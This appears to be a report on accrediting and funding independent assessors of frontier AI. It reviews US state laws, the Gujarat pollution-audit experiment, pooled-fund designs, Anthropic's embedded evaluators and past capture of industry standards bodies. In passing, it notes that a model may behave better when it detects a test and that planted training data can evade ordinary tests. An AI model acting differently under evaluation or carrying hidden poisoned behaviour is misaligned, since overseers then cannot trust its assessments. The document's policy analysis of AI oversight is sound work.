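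An AI standards body could keep a similar log of accreditations and assessments. The most useful entry would be made when an assessment starts, before anyone knows the result. Suppose M is dangerous and each assessor has a 20% chance of missing this, independently of the others. A developer that secretly commissions three assessments has a 49% chance of getting at least one pass, which it can publish while withholding the other results. If the body recognised only assessments logged at the start, outsiders would see three entries and one report, and could ask about the other two. The log would also show when an assessor worked outside its accredited scope.

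The comparison is imperfect. Google knows which certificates it has requested, so it can recognise a false one at once. Nobody outside M's developer has a list of correct findings about M, so a log could expose a missing or unauthorised assessment but not a wrong one. Browser makers could also punish an authority by refusing its certificates, which destroyed DigiNotar's business within weeks. An AI standards body would need customers, governments or developers equally willing to reject a discredited assessor's work.

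### What American lawmakers have chosen

Several US states have begun to decide who may assess AI, and two federal proposals would do the same. Kalkar and colleagues compare these measures, which differ in whether they license assessors and whether they require assessments.

| Measure | Who approves assessors | Who must undergo assessment | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Government Operations Agency, which designates IVOs | Nobody | Signed 9 September 2026; designation criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
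| California AB 1405 | The same agency, which registers AI auditors | Nobody, but only registered auditors may carry out covered audits | Enacted September 2026; registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | No designated authority | Large frontier developers, every year | Signed 6 July 2026; audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Department of Consumer Protection, for up to five IVOs | Nobody; the pilot is voluntary | Passed May 2026 |
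| FRONTIER AI Act (federal) | Department of Commerce | Very large frontier developers, every six months | Introduced July 2026; still a proposal |

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is an assessor that a public authority has licensed or designated. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes SB 813 as a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessments, though Connecticut had passed its pilot four months earlier. However, the law, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, expressly does not require anyone who develops, deploys or operates an AI system to hire an IVO or undergo an audit.

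SB 813 creates something close to open accreditation. Individuals, universities, non-profits and companies that audit AI can all apply. The agency must publish its criteria and consider each applicant's expertise, management of conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses. It must also write procedures for suspending or terminating a designation for reasons such as false statements, poor documentation and cybersecurity lapses. Each IVO must report annually on its methods and on funding changes that affect its independence.

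Two of the six features are weaker. The law does not set up an appeals procedure for rejected applicants or require the agency to publish its reasons for each decision, though the agency could add both. Competing AI companies will also have some influence over the criteria, since the working groups that advise the agency must include their engineers as well as AI safety experts. That is reasonable when the companies have so much of the expertise, provided the agency makes the final decision.

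The public registry under AB 1405 will list AI auditors and accept reports of misconduct by them, according to the legislative digest on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A registered auditor may not negotiate for a job with the company it is auditing, or retaliate against its own employees for whistleblowing. The agency can investigate violations and remove an auditor from the registry. Registration thus identifies auditors and lets the agency discipline them, whereas designation under SB 813 is a judgement that they have relevant expertise. A buyer who confused the two could mistake registration for evidence of skill.

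Illinois took almost the opposite approach from SB 813. It will make developers hire auditors without naming anyone to approve them. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the annual audit as a significant step beyond the California and New York laws on large developers. The auditor will examine whether the developer has complied with the act, which requires developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* adds that the law sets rules on access, record-keeping and publication of the audit results. But the law requires only that auditors be competent and financially independent of the developer, so the developer will be the first to judge whether its own auditor is competent.

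An Illinois developer could hire an IVO designated by California, and that designation would be useful evidence of competence. But there may be few designated IVOs when the first Illinois audits begin. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 as the start of the audit obligations, which is also California's deadline for finishing its criteria. The companies that signed the White House Accord are supposed to hire external auditors even sooner, by the end of 2026.

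Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork of state laws, while Davis Wright Tremaine considers the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois similar enough to form a de facto national standard. Both can be right, because the laws place similar duties on developers but the states have made very different decisions about who may check compliance.

Connecticut's pilot doesn't require companies to undergo verification, but those that pass can obtain what Kalkar and colleagues call "evidentiary support" in civil cases. Under SB 813, a court may also consider the fact that an audit took place, but may not treat it as conclusive. The more legal protection an audit provides, the more a developer gains from a lenient auditor, so Connecticut has particular reason to supervise its IVOs closely.

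The FRONTIER AI Act would combine compulsory assessment with a licence for the assessor. A separate federal discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, also proposes audits every six months by licensed IVOs. It would have CAISI, the government's testing centre, issue the licences, and would override some state laws on AI. National licensing would end the confusion between states, but everyone would depend on one office, and CAISI has had an unstable year.

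### A tiered qualification for auditors

None of these laws sets out a training path for assessors. Brundage and colleagues propose one, called the Frontier AI Auditor Accreditation Program. Its foundational tier would test candidates' knowledge of AI systems, audit methods and professional ethics. They could then add specialist endorsements in areas such as biosecurity, cybersecurity, alignment or capability evaluation. An organisation could earn accreditation through its qualified staff and its quality-control procedures.

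The endorsements matter because no one person can judge everything about a frontier model. The lead assessor for test T, which concerns cyberattacks, might need a cybersecurity endorsement but no knowledge of viruses. A graduate student without accreditation could still analyse the data in a limited role, which is one way the proposal would train new assessors. Kalkar and colleagues would restrict organisations in the same way. An IVO that can assess AI tutors for schools should not automatically be allowed to assess whether a company's AI can carry out cyberattacks.

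Certificates can show what people knew on the day of the exam but not how well they work afterwards. Brundage and colleagues therefore want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American non-profit created after the Enron scandal to oversee the auditors of listed companies. This body would set standards for auditors, inspect their work, fine them and revoke their credentials. It could check an audit by having a second auditor repeat it.

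This body would be private and could pay more than government salaries, but a government would have to approve its standards. To make capture harder, many of its board members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries, and several governments could have the power to appoint and remove them. Sharing that power would protect the body from any one government but might make it slower, particularly if the governments disagreed about AI. Brundage and colleagues accept that legislation may take time and expect customers, investors and insurers to press for good audits in the meantime.

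Kalkar and colleagues would have the oversight body inspect a mix of randomly chosen assessments, assessments with serious consequences and assessments that had drawn credible complaints. It would accept each one, accept it with corrections or find it materially deficient. An IVO with unsupported conclusions would have to repeat the analysis at its own expense, and one with serious or repeated failures could receive no new work while the body reconsidered its designation. The researchers also insist that the body never carry out assessments itself, because it would then be judging its own competitors.

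### The case for an AI Audit Standards Board

Accreditors also need to know what a good audit consists of, which keeps changing. In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue that a permanent board should be responsible for defining this. They distinguish standards for AI systems, which specify what a system or its developer must do, from standards for audits, which specify how to check that they do it. The board would maintain the audit standards.

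Their main argument is that fixed standards go out of date too quickly. In less than a year, ChatGPT moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and gained the ability to interpret images, then to generate them. An audit standard that suited the original product would have missed many of the new risks. Sometimes the danger comes from other people's software. AutoGPT, a program released in early 2023, connected several copies of a model and set them to work on plans with many steps, although experts had assumed that a text-only model could not carry out long projects. No internal audit of the model had tested for this.

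The board would also look beyond the finished model by promoting audits of training, data and a company's safety culture. Manheim and colleagues compare AI to medicines and nuclear power, where inspectors examine the whole process because they cannot tell from the final product alone whether it is safe. For example, someone might have planted harmful examples in a model's training data, with effects that ordinary tests miss. The board would keep consulting the public and other affected groups as well as developers. Manheim and colleagues think industry-led standards lack credibility and ordinary regulation tends to become a static barrier.

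The examples are good evidence that a fixed checklist is not enough, but weaker evidence for a board, because they don't show that a board would have anticipated AutoGPT or revised its rules in time. If the audit method changes every few months, customers will also struggle to compare a model assessed in March with one assessed in September. The board could reduce this problem by keeping a stable core of tests and adding new ones. Manheim and colleagues also acknowledge that regulatory capture has occurred in pharmaceuticals, one of the fields they use as a model, so the board would need safeguards against capture.

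A standards board could be part of the proposed auditor of auditors or separate from it. A combined body could quickly use the failures it found in inspections to improve the rules. But a separate inspector might be more willing to report that an auditor had followed every rule and still missed the danger, since that finding would embarrass whoever wrote the rules.

### Is AI testing too immature to accredit?

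Accreditation works well for kettles because laboratories agree on what temperature is dangerous and how to measure it. There is no comparable agreement for frontier AI. Kalkar and colleagues, who support designation, admit that there are not yet standards or institutions for judging whether an evaluator is competent or a method is valid. An official mark might give customers confidence in methods that later turn out to be worthless. It could also protect the first firms to receive it, because newcomers with better methods would have to pass tests based on the old ones.

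The usual reply is that criteria can start low and rise in stages. An accreditor can already check whether an assessor has relevant expertise, keeps proper records, protects secrets and declares conflicts of interest. As researchers validate particular methods, the accreditor can make them compulsory. Kalkar and colleagues would have assessors state openly when no reliable method exists for a question, and would count "insufficient evidence" as a legitimate finding. Staged criteria answer the objection only if the mark shows which stage the accreditation has reached. If customers see the same logo in 2027 and 2032, they are likely to assume that the earlier accreditation meets the later standard.

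Proficiency tests, which forensic laboratories already use, let accreditors check assessors' skill before the science is mature. Suppose the accreditor plants ten known faults in test models and requires the assessor to find at least eight. A good firm that finds each fault 90% of the time has a 93% chance of passing. A weak firm that finds each fault half the time has a 5.5% chance. Doubling the test to 20 faults, with a pass mark of 16, raises the good firm's chance to about 96% and cuts the weak firm's to 0.6%.

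These figures assume that the planted faults are independent and as hard to find as real ones. They may be easier to find, because the accreditor can plant only the kinds it already knows about. An assessor may also try harder when it knows it is being tested, much as a model may behave better when it detects a test. Kalkar and colleagues suggest hiding some of the proficiency tests among an assessor's ordinary jobs, where feasible. Even then, a pass would show only that the assessor could find known types of fault, which is far less than a guarantee about M but more than anyone can learn from a list of approved names.

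### Accreditation shopping and the shortage of experts

Assessors can apply to whichever accreditor is easiest to satisfy, just as developers can seek out a lenient assessor. Accreditors that depend on fees from the assessors they approve have a reason to be accommodating, because a rejected applicant can pay a different one. EU countries avoid direct competition between accreditors by each having a single national accreditation body, whereas several operate in the United States.

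A weak firm can get past even strict accreditors if it can keep applying. The weak firm in the example above has a 5.5% chance of passing one ten-fault test. If it applies to five accreditors with independent tests, it has about a 25% chance of passing at least one. If every member of the standards body then recognises any accredited assessor, a single lucky pass gives the firm access to the whole market, much as one compromised certificate authority could once issue trusted certificates for any website. State licences could create the same problem if other states or customers accepted them without checking how the issuing state had tested the applicant.

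Public records would also help here. Accreditors could publish refusals as well as approvals, require applicants to disclose earlier failures, and share the results of proficiency tests. They could also observe each other's assessments, as UKAS and its peers do. A single accreditor would remove the problem, but a qualified firm it wrongly rejected could not apply elsewhere, so an independent appeal would be more important.

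The shortage of experts is harder to solve. Kalkar and colleagues report that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of frontier companies and the evaluators those companies already hire. Many of them know each other socially and have similar ideas about which risks matter, so a new firm may not bring a new perspective. The accreditor also needs experts from this pool to set its exams and inspect its assessors, which leaves fewer people to do the assessments.

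Strict independence rules further shrink the pool of qualified assessors. Many people who understand frontier models own shares in the companies that build them, and an employee who leaves a private company may be unable to sell those shares quickly. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in a company they audit, but let others on the team do so if they disclose it. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people, someone who had recently left a frontier company could take a narrow technical role under a lead auditor from elsewhere. This keeps useful knowledge in the audit, but a lead who depends on that specialist may not know enough to challenge the specialist's findings.

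Universities are another source of assessors, since many researchers already have some of the technical skills and could do audits alongside their research. Training them would take time, and some will be funded by AI companies or hope to work for them. If lawmakers demand audits faster than accreditors can qualify assessors, developers will have to wait or accreditors will have to lower their standards. Brundage and colleagues therefore want regular public reports on how many audits the field can carry out at a given quality, so that governments can set deadlines accordingly.

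## Who should choose and pay the assessor?

If a developer chooses and pays its own assessor and decides whether to rehire it each year, even an accredited assessor has a reason to be lenient, whether or not anyone asks it to be. Suppose an assessor makes $200,000 profit on each annual audit and usually keeps a satisfied client for five years. If an honest report drives the client away after the first audit, the assessor loses the $800,000 profit it could have expected from the next four.

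Credit ratings went wrong in this way before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid rating agencies to grade their securities, and a bank that did not get the top grade from one agency could go to another. Investors relied on the grades until the housing market collapsed. As Kalkar and colleagues note, the government had designated these agencies, so official approval did not remove their incentive to please clients.

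### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential have had to hire a certified auditor every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. As safeguards, the court that set up the scheme required the regulator to recertify audit teams every two years, barred audit firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and made false reports grounds for losing certification.

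But the plants still chose and paid their auditors. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees, but the plants reported paying about 24,000 (roughly $480) on average. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator. It covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to the audits. Chance decided which 233 plants moved to a new system and which 240 stayed under the old one. The new system made four changes:

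1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat readings earned more. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

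Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, without warning the plants' auditors. For particulates, a common air pollutant, the auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. The auditors had reported 73% of their readings as just below the limit, compared with only 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, they had falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

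The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the plants where the researchers had assigned them, so the improvement came from the change in incentives and not from hiring more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread.) The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had disconnected the utilities of about a tenth of the sampled plants.

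The new system didn't end false reporting. Auditors still reported 39% of particulate readings as just below the limit, while 14% of repeat readings fell in that range. Plants also weren't significantly more likely to submit an audit. Because all four changes were introduced together, the experiment can't separate their effects. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat readings, a plant could bribe an auditor who was paid a flat fee, and if plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business. They caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

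### What could carry over to AI?

A standards body could copy the assignment and payment rules without an agreed way to measure a model's danger. It could set a fee that covers the work, pay it from a common fund and prevent the developer from dismissing the assessor. It could also repeat some assessments at random, but the results would be harder to interpret than in Gujarat, where both teams used the same standard procedure on the same chimney and compared the result with a legal limit. Two competent teams testing an AI model may get different results because one wrote better prompts or had more time to retrain the model.

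Paying assessors for accuracy would therefore be risky. A bonus for matching the second team's results would give them a reason to run only the most conventional tests and avoid new methods that might find a hidden danger. The bonus would be safer in a proficiency test with planted faults, where the body would know the right answer.

Random assignment would also work less well with so few qualified assessors. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms were active in the first year. If only two firms can judge whether a model helps with biological weapons, a random draw gives the developer the one it prefers half the time. AI assessors also depend more on the developer's cooperation. Gujarat's auditors needed about a day per visit, while an assessor inside an AI company may need months of help from its staff. Even if the developer can't dismiss the assessor, it can delay the work by answering questions slowly.

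The effect on pollution would be the hardest to copy, because a voluntary body can't cut off a developer's electricity. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including a duty to fix the problems the testers find. Better payment rules might therefore lead assessors to report more honestly on AI models without making the models much safer.

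### Anthropic's two kinds of evaluator

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised embedded evaluators in September 2026, and each chooses its own. Anthropic first chose the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years.

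Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work. It said this was because the work is urgent, and that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. On the day Anthropic announced the deal, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They asked that no frontier company own or govern an evaluator, that the two have no other significant business together, and that no payment depend on the findings.

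Accenture has other business with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group to sell Claude to large organisations, and Anthropic (2025) said about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. On a plain reading of the letter's terms, this business rules Accenture out. A damaging report on Claude could hurt Accenture's sales, even if its evaluation fee were guaranteed.

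Kalkar and colleagues would bar assessors from selling advice to the companies they assess, much as American law restricts what financial auditors may sell to their audit clients. This rule might not cover Accenture, because its conflict comes from selling Anthropic's product to other companies. A standards body would need a wider rule to cover that conflict, and the wider rule would exclude many of the large firms with enough staff for the work.

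The arrangement has some safeguards. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the deal is not exclusive. Accenture will also evaluate other developers, which would make it less dependent on Anthropic's fees, and Anthropic will use other evaluators, which might notice something Accenture missed or played down.

METR avoids the payment problem by relying on donations, and says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics such as David Sacks still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR needs access to unreleased models, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that AI companies have given it free use of their models for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Developers can withdraw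 these benefits even though they don't pay METR.

### The fight over what evaluators may publish

Developers can also reward or punish an assessor by controlling what it can publish. Some existing contracts let a lab block publication of confidential information, according to one that Reuters saw. One proposal in the autumn talks would have stopped evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. This would have protected trade secrets but left the evaluator with only one source of embedded work.

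NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the more generous terms that Anthropic announced for METR in mid-October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may object to these in public without revealing what they conceal.

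METR is in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of evaluators. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but have similar publication rights, while those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started in the lowest tier by reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review. Testing a new partner before trusting it with more secrets is sensible, but it lets the company under review decide whether to reward its evaluator with a promotion. An independent panel could make that decision instead, using published criteria.

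In its November report on Anthropic, METR concluded from about 11 weeks of internal data and staff interviews that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up too.

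METR did this work separately from the embedded programme. It is encouraging that METR could publish an awkward conclusion about a company preparing to sell shares, especially since Anthropic's chief executive had just called for a slowdown. But readers have to take much of the supporting evidence on trust.

A company can also change how a report reads without changing its conclusions. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, citing Reuters, says OpenAI altered the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report on the July attack on Hugging Face and removed non-public information. The researchers said the main conclusions had not changed. If assessors published their own version, outsiders could compare the two.

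### The White House Accord

The signatories of the White House Accord are to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, so the question of who chooses and pays the auditors is urgent. At their meeting with officials on 3 December, the signatories also agreed to form internal teams by the same deadline, according to CNA. They committed to having minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

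The Accord doesn't say who is qualified to be an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it also doesn't define independence or explain how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that had helped design the safeguards under review, restrict it to a narrow question and still claim to have complied. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, so her firm could gain from the stricter qualifications she recommends. But her reading of the Accord doesn't depend on that interest, and RBC-Ukraine also reports that the agreement has no clear instructions for the reviews. The December milestones that CNA lists don't specify auditors' qualifications either.

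Desai also warns that smaller developers will be unable to take part if assessments become too expensive. The choice of who pays therefore affects competition between developers as well as the honesty of reports.

### How a pooled fund would work

Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fund that would pay for independent assessments. One body would decide which assessors are qualified, while a separately governed fund administrator would collect the money, assign the assessors and pay them. Neither developers nor assessors would help govern the administrator.

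Under this proposal, a law would oblige companies to pay in advance. The fee would reflect the expected work, such as how many families of models the company has, how much they have changed and how complex they are to assess. It would also follow a sliding scale so that smaller firms paid less. A public body would approve the fund's budget and fees, and an outside auditor would check its accounts every year. The money would go into five accounts:

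- **Core verification** pays for the assessments themselves.
- **The protected reserve** pays for repeat assessments, retests and responses to incidents. Neither the companies that pay nor the original assessor can veto this work.
- **Shared methods and new entrants** provides grants for training, reusable tests and proficiency exams.
- **Public reporting** covers the publication of combined findings.
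- **Administration and oversight** covers security, appeals, financial audits and the work of assigning assessors.

Assessors would bid for each assessment by submitting a plan. A committee would first reject bidders that lacked the necessary skill or security, then compare the cost of the remaining bids. Where several firms qualified, it could rotate the work among them. A developer could object to an assessor with a documented conflict or missing qualification, but it could not pick a replacement. The administrator would pay in stages, for instance when the assessor had collected the data and when it delivered the final report. The assessor would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults.

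This would remove most of the developer's financial power over the assessor, but price competition could cause trouble, as it did in Gujarat, where auditors competed by charging less than a proper audit cost. Kalkar and colleagues would counter this by considering the quality of each firm's past work. A fixed fee like the one in the experiment would be simpler, and probably safer while assessments are hard to compare.

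A voluntary body like SAFA would also lack the legal power to collect fees. It could copy the way Meta funds its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts on Meta's platforms. Meta initially put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund the board for six years, so it could not take the money back after an unwelcome decision. The board will still need more money from Meta when the trust runs out.

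### Dividing a $10 million bill

Kalkar and colleagues don't provide a formula for the fees. An example with invented figures shows why the choice of formula matters. One large developer and four small ones need a $10 million pool to pay for five assessments at $2 million each. The large developer has annual revenue of $9 billion and uses 60% of the group's computing power, while each small one has revenue of $250 million and uses 10%. The body attributes 40% of the total risk to the large developer's model and 15% to each of the others.

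| Fee rule | Large member pays | Each small member pays | Small member's fee as a share of its revenue | Money left if the large member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal fees | $2 million | $2 million | 0.8% | $8 million |
| By revenue | $9 million | $0.25 million | 0.1% | $1 million |
| By computing used | $6 million | $1 million | 0.4% | $4 million |
| By risk | $4 million | $1.5 million | 0.6% | $6 million |

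The last column shows the large member's influence. If it leaves, the other four still need $8 million for their own assessments. Their equal fees cover this, so threatening to leave gives the large member little financial leverage. But equal fees are hardest on small members, who pay 0.8% of revenue while the large member pays about 0.02%. A start-up with no revenue would also owe $2 million.

Fees based on revenue are the easiest for a newcomer to afford, but if the large member left, the remaining fees would cover only half an assessment. That member could therefore have a lot of influence by threatening to leave, even with only one vote out of five. The body would also have to decide which revenue to count. A company like Google earns most of its money from products other than AI models, while a young developer may have a dangerous model and no sales.

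Charging by computing power is closer to charging for capability, because more capable models generally take more computing power to train. It would still undercharge a developer that found a way to build a dangerous model with little computing power. It also gives members a reason to under-report how much they use, and assessors may need accurate figures to find undeclared models.

A risk-based fee charges the most for the models that need the most attention, but it can be hard on a small specialist. If one small member builds a biology model and the body raises its risk score to equal the large member's, its fee rises from $1.5 million to $3.2 million, about 1.3% of its revenue. Members would also dispute their scores to save money. The body should therefore set the fee before the assessment, using facts such as the model's intended uses and the tools it can operate, so that neither the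 developer nor the fund gains financially from a particular finding.

A compromise is to charge by revenue but cap any one member's share at half the pool. The large developer would pay $5 million and each small one $1.25 million, or 0.5% of its revenue. If the large developer left, the others would be $3 million short of what they needed, compared with $7 million without the cap. If members had paid $3 million in advance into a reserve they could not withdraw from, it would cover that shortfall for a year while they found the money elsewhere.

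## How have industry-led standards bodies failed?

A member that pays most of a standards body's bills can influence it by threatening to leave. In older industries, companies have also gained control of shared standards through committee seats, packed meetings and undisclosed patents, often at little cost. The evidence that companies influenced these standards is stronger than the evidence that they made them worse. Manipulating a committee doesn't always lower the quality of a standard, and standards can be poor for other reasons.

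### An answer from the boiler committee

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) is a non-profit whose volunteers write safety codes. Its boiler code was advisory, but 46 states had adopted it by the time the U.S. Supreme Court decided *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982). A heating boiler can explode if it runs short of water, so the code required a device that cut off the fuel when the water fell to the lowest visible part of a gauge.

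McDonnell & Miller (M&M) had dominated the market for these devices for decades. A newcomer, Hydrolevel, sold one with a short time delay, so that bubbles and surges would not shut the boiler down needlessly. In early 1971 Hydrolevel won over an important M&M customer, Brooklyn Union Gas.

John James, a vice president of M&M, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and some colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, who worked for an insurer whose parent company acquired M&M within the year. James and Hardin helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code, and worded it to draw a negative answer. Another M&M executive signed it. As was routine, ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, who could reply without consulting his subcommittee as long as he called the reply "unofficial". An ASME employee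 then signed Hardin's answer without checking it and sent it on the society's letterhead.

The answer was that a time delay gave "no positive assurance" that the water would stay above a dangerous level. That was misleading, because safety also depended on where the installer put the sensor. Suppose the water falls by 1 centimetre a minute and the device waits one minute. If the sensor is 2 centimetres above the lowest permitted level, the device cuts off the fuel while the water is still 1 centimetre above that level. M&M nevertheless told its salesmen to say that Hydrolevel's product failed the code.

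Hydrolevel found out months later and demanded a correction. By then James chaired the subcommittee. In June 1972 ASME wrote that the code did not prohibit time delays, but it also "confirmed the intent" of the earlier answer and ended the letter with a warning that James had suggested. Customers remained wary. After a newspaper article in 1974, ASME investigated and cleared its officials without discovering that James had helped write the original question. James revealed this when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel sued, but before the trial it had sold all its assets except the lawsuit for salvage value.

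*Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (Hoke, 2011) reports that M&M settled for $725,000 and the insurer for $75,000. ASME did not settle, arguing that it was not responsible for volunteers who had acted for their own employers. Six of the nine Supreme Court justices found it liable. According to the main opinion, customers had believed the letter because it carried ASME's name, and only ASME could systematically supervise the people who used that name. Holding ASME liable only for conduct it had approved would, on this reasoning, give it a reason not to monitor them. The three dissenters feared that ASME, which received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone, might stop answering them if one fraudulent reply could ruin it.

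Hoke puts the final judgment against ASME at $4.5 million. ASME kept answering questions but began publishing them with its replies. It also found and corrected a few errors.

The boiler code never changed during this affair, so the case is evidence of a dishonest interpretation rather than a bad standard. M&M may also have influenced the text of other rules. The U.S. Supreme Court quoted a 1973 internal memo in which an M&M executive credited James with persuading code-making bodies to "'legislate' in favor of M&M products" and linked this to a market share above 70%. The court did not examine whether those rules were worse as a result.

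A body like SAFA would have to interpret its rules constantly, since nobody can write a test that anticipates every model. For instance, someone would have to decide whether a retrained version of an old model counts as new. That decision could delay a competitor's product by a month without a vote by the members.

### Filling the room

The National Electrical Code sets rules for wiring in American buildings. The National Fire Protection Association, whose members include companies, firefighters and insurers, revises it every three years. In 1980 the code allowed electricians to run wires through steel tubing, called conduit. Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, proposed that the code allow plastic too. A panel of professionals approved the proposal, which then needed a simple majority at the association's annual meeting.

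The steel companies packed the meeting. Led by Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, they recruited 230 people to join the association and vote no. Allied Tube's 155 recruits included employees from divisions that sold no electrical products and the wife of a sales director. The companies spent more than $100,000 on fees and expenses. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits where to sit and when to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. Without the recruits, it would have passed by 390 to 164, assuming they all voted against it.

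The association's board rejected Indian Head's appeal because the steel companies had circumvented the rules but not broken them. A jury then found that Allied Tube had violated antitrust law and awarded $3.8 million in lost profits, which the law triples. Allied Tube argued that it was protected because antitrust law generally lets companies lobby governments, and many governments copied the code. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this defence by seven votes to two. It held that an association that includes competitors does not count as a legislature, and that a member cannot justify its conduct merely by showing that it followed the association's rules. Those rules must also prevent members with a financial interest from biasing the process.

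It is harder to say whether the vote produced a worse code. The fear that plastic conduit would give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire had some scientific basis, and the jury found that Allied Tube's concern about safety was at least partly genuine. The 1984 edition allowed plastic conduit in buildings of fewer than three storeys. The packed vote therefore probably kept a useful product out of low buildings for one edition, but unrestricted approval might have been a mistake.

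The vote on Office Open XML, the file format that Microsoft's Office programs use, is more disputed. Microsoft wanted the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to adopt the format as a standard when some governments were beginning to prefer open formats. National standards bodies vote on such proposals. In the first ballot, which closed in September 2007, only 53% of the participating members that voted yes or no supported the format, short of the required two-thirds.

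In Sweden, some of Microsoft's business partners joined the national committee shortly before it voted. A Microsoft employee had offered partners marketing support in connection with the vote, an offer the company later called a mistake. The Swedish body cancelled the result, officially because one participant had voted more than once.

Delegates met in Geneva in February 2008 to work through objections and agree on changes to the text. Several countries then changed their votes, and the format passed with 75% support. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed without success.

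Both sides had commercial motives, since IBM backed a rival format and campaigned against Microsoft's. The recruitment in Sweden is good evidence of an attempt to influence a vote, but the cancelled Swedish result helped neither side, and the objections led to revisions. Critics still thought the format was too long and too closely tied to Microsoft's own products, and the recruitment does not settle whether they were right about the standard's quality.

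### A patent nobody mentioned

JEDEC is an industry association that writes standards for computer memory so that chips from different makers work in the same machines. It adopted the SDRAM standard in 1993 and an improved version, DDR SDRAM, in 1998. DDR SDRAM included four inventions that the technology company Rambus had patented, according to Quimbee's case summary *Rambus Inc. v. FTC*. Rambus had taken part in JEDEC meetings without telling the other members about its patents and patent applications on the technology. After the industry had adopted the technology, Rambus sued chip makers for infringement.

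An example with invented numbers shows why the timing was valuable. A chip maker plans to sell 100 million chips, and an unpatented design would cost it 1 cent more per chip than the patented one. Before the vote, it would pay at most $1 million for a licence. Once it has built its production around the standard, switching would cost $40 million, so the patent holder can demand almost that much.

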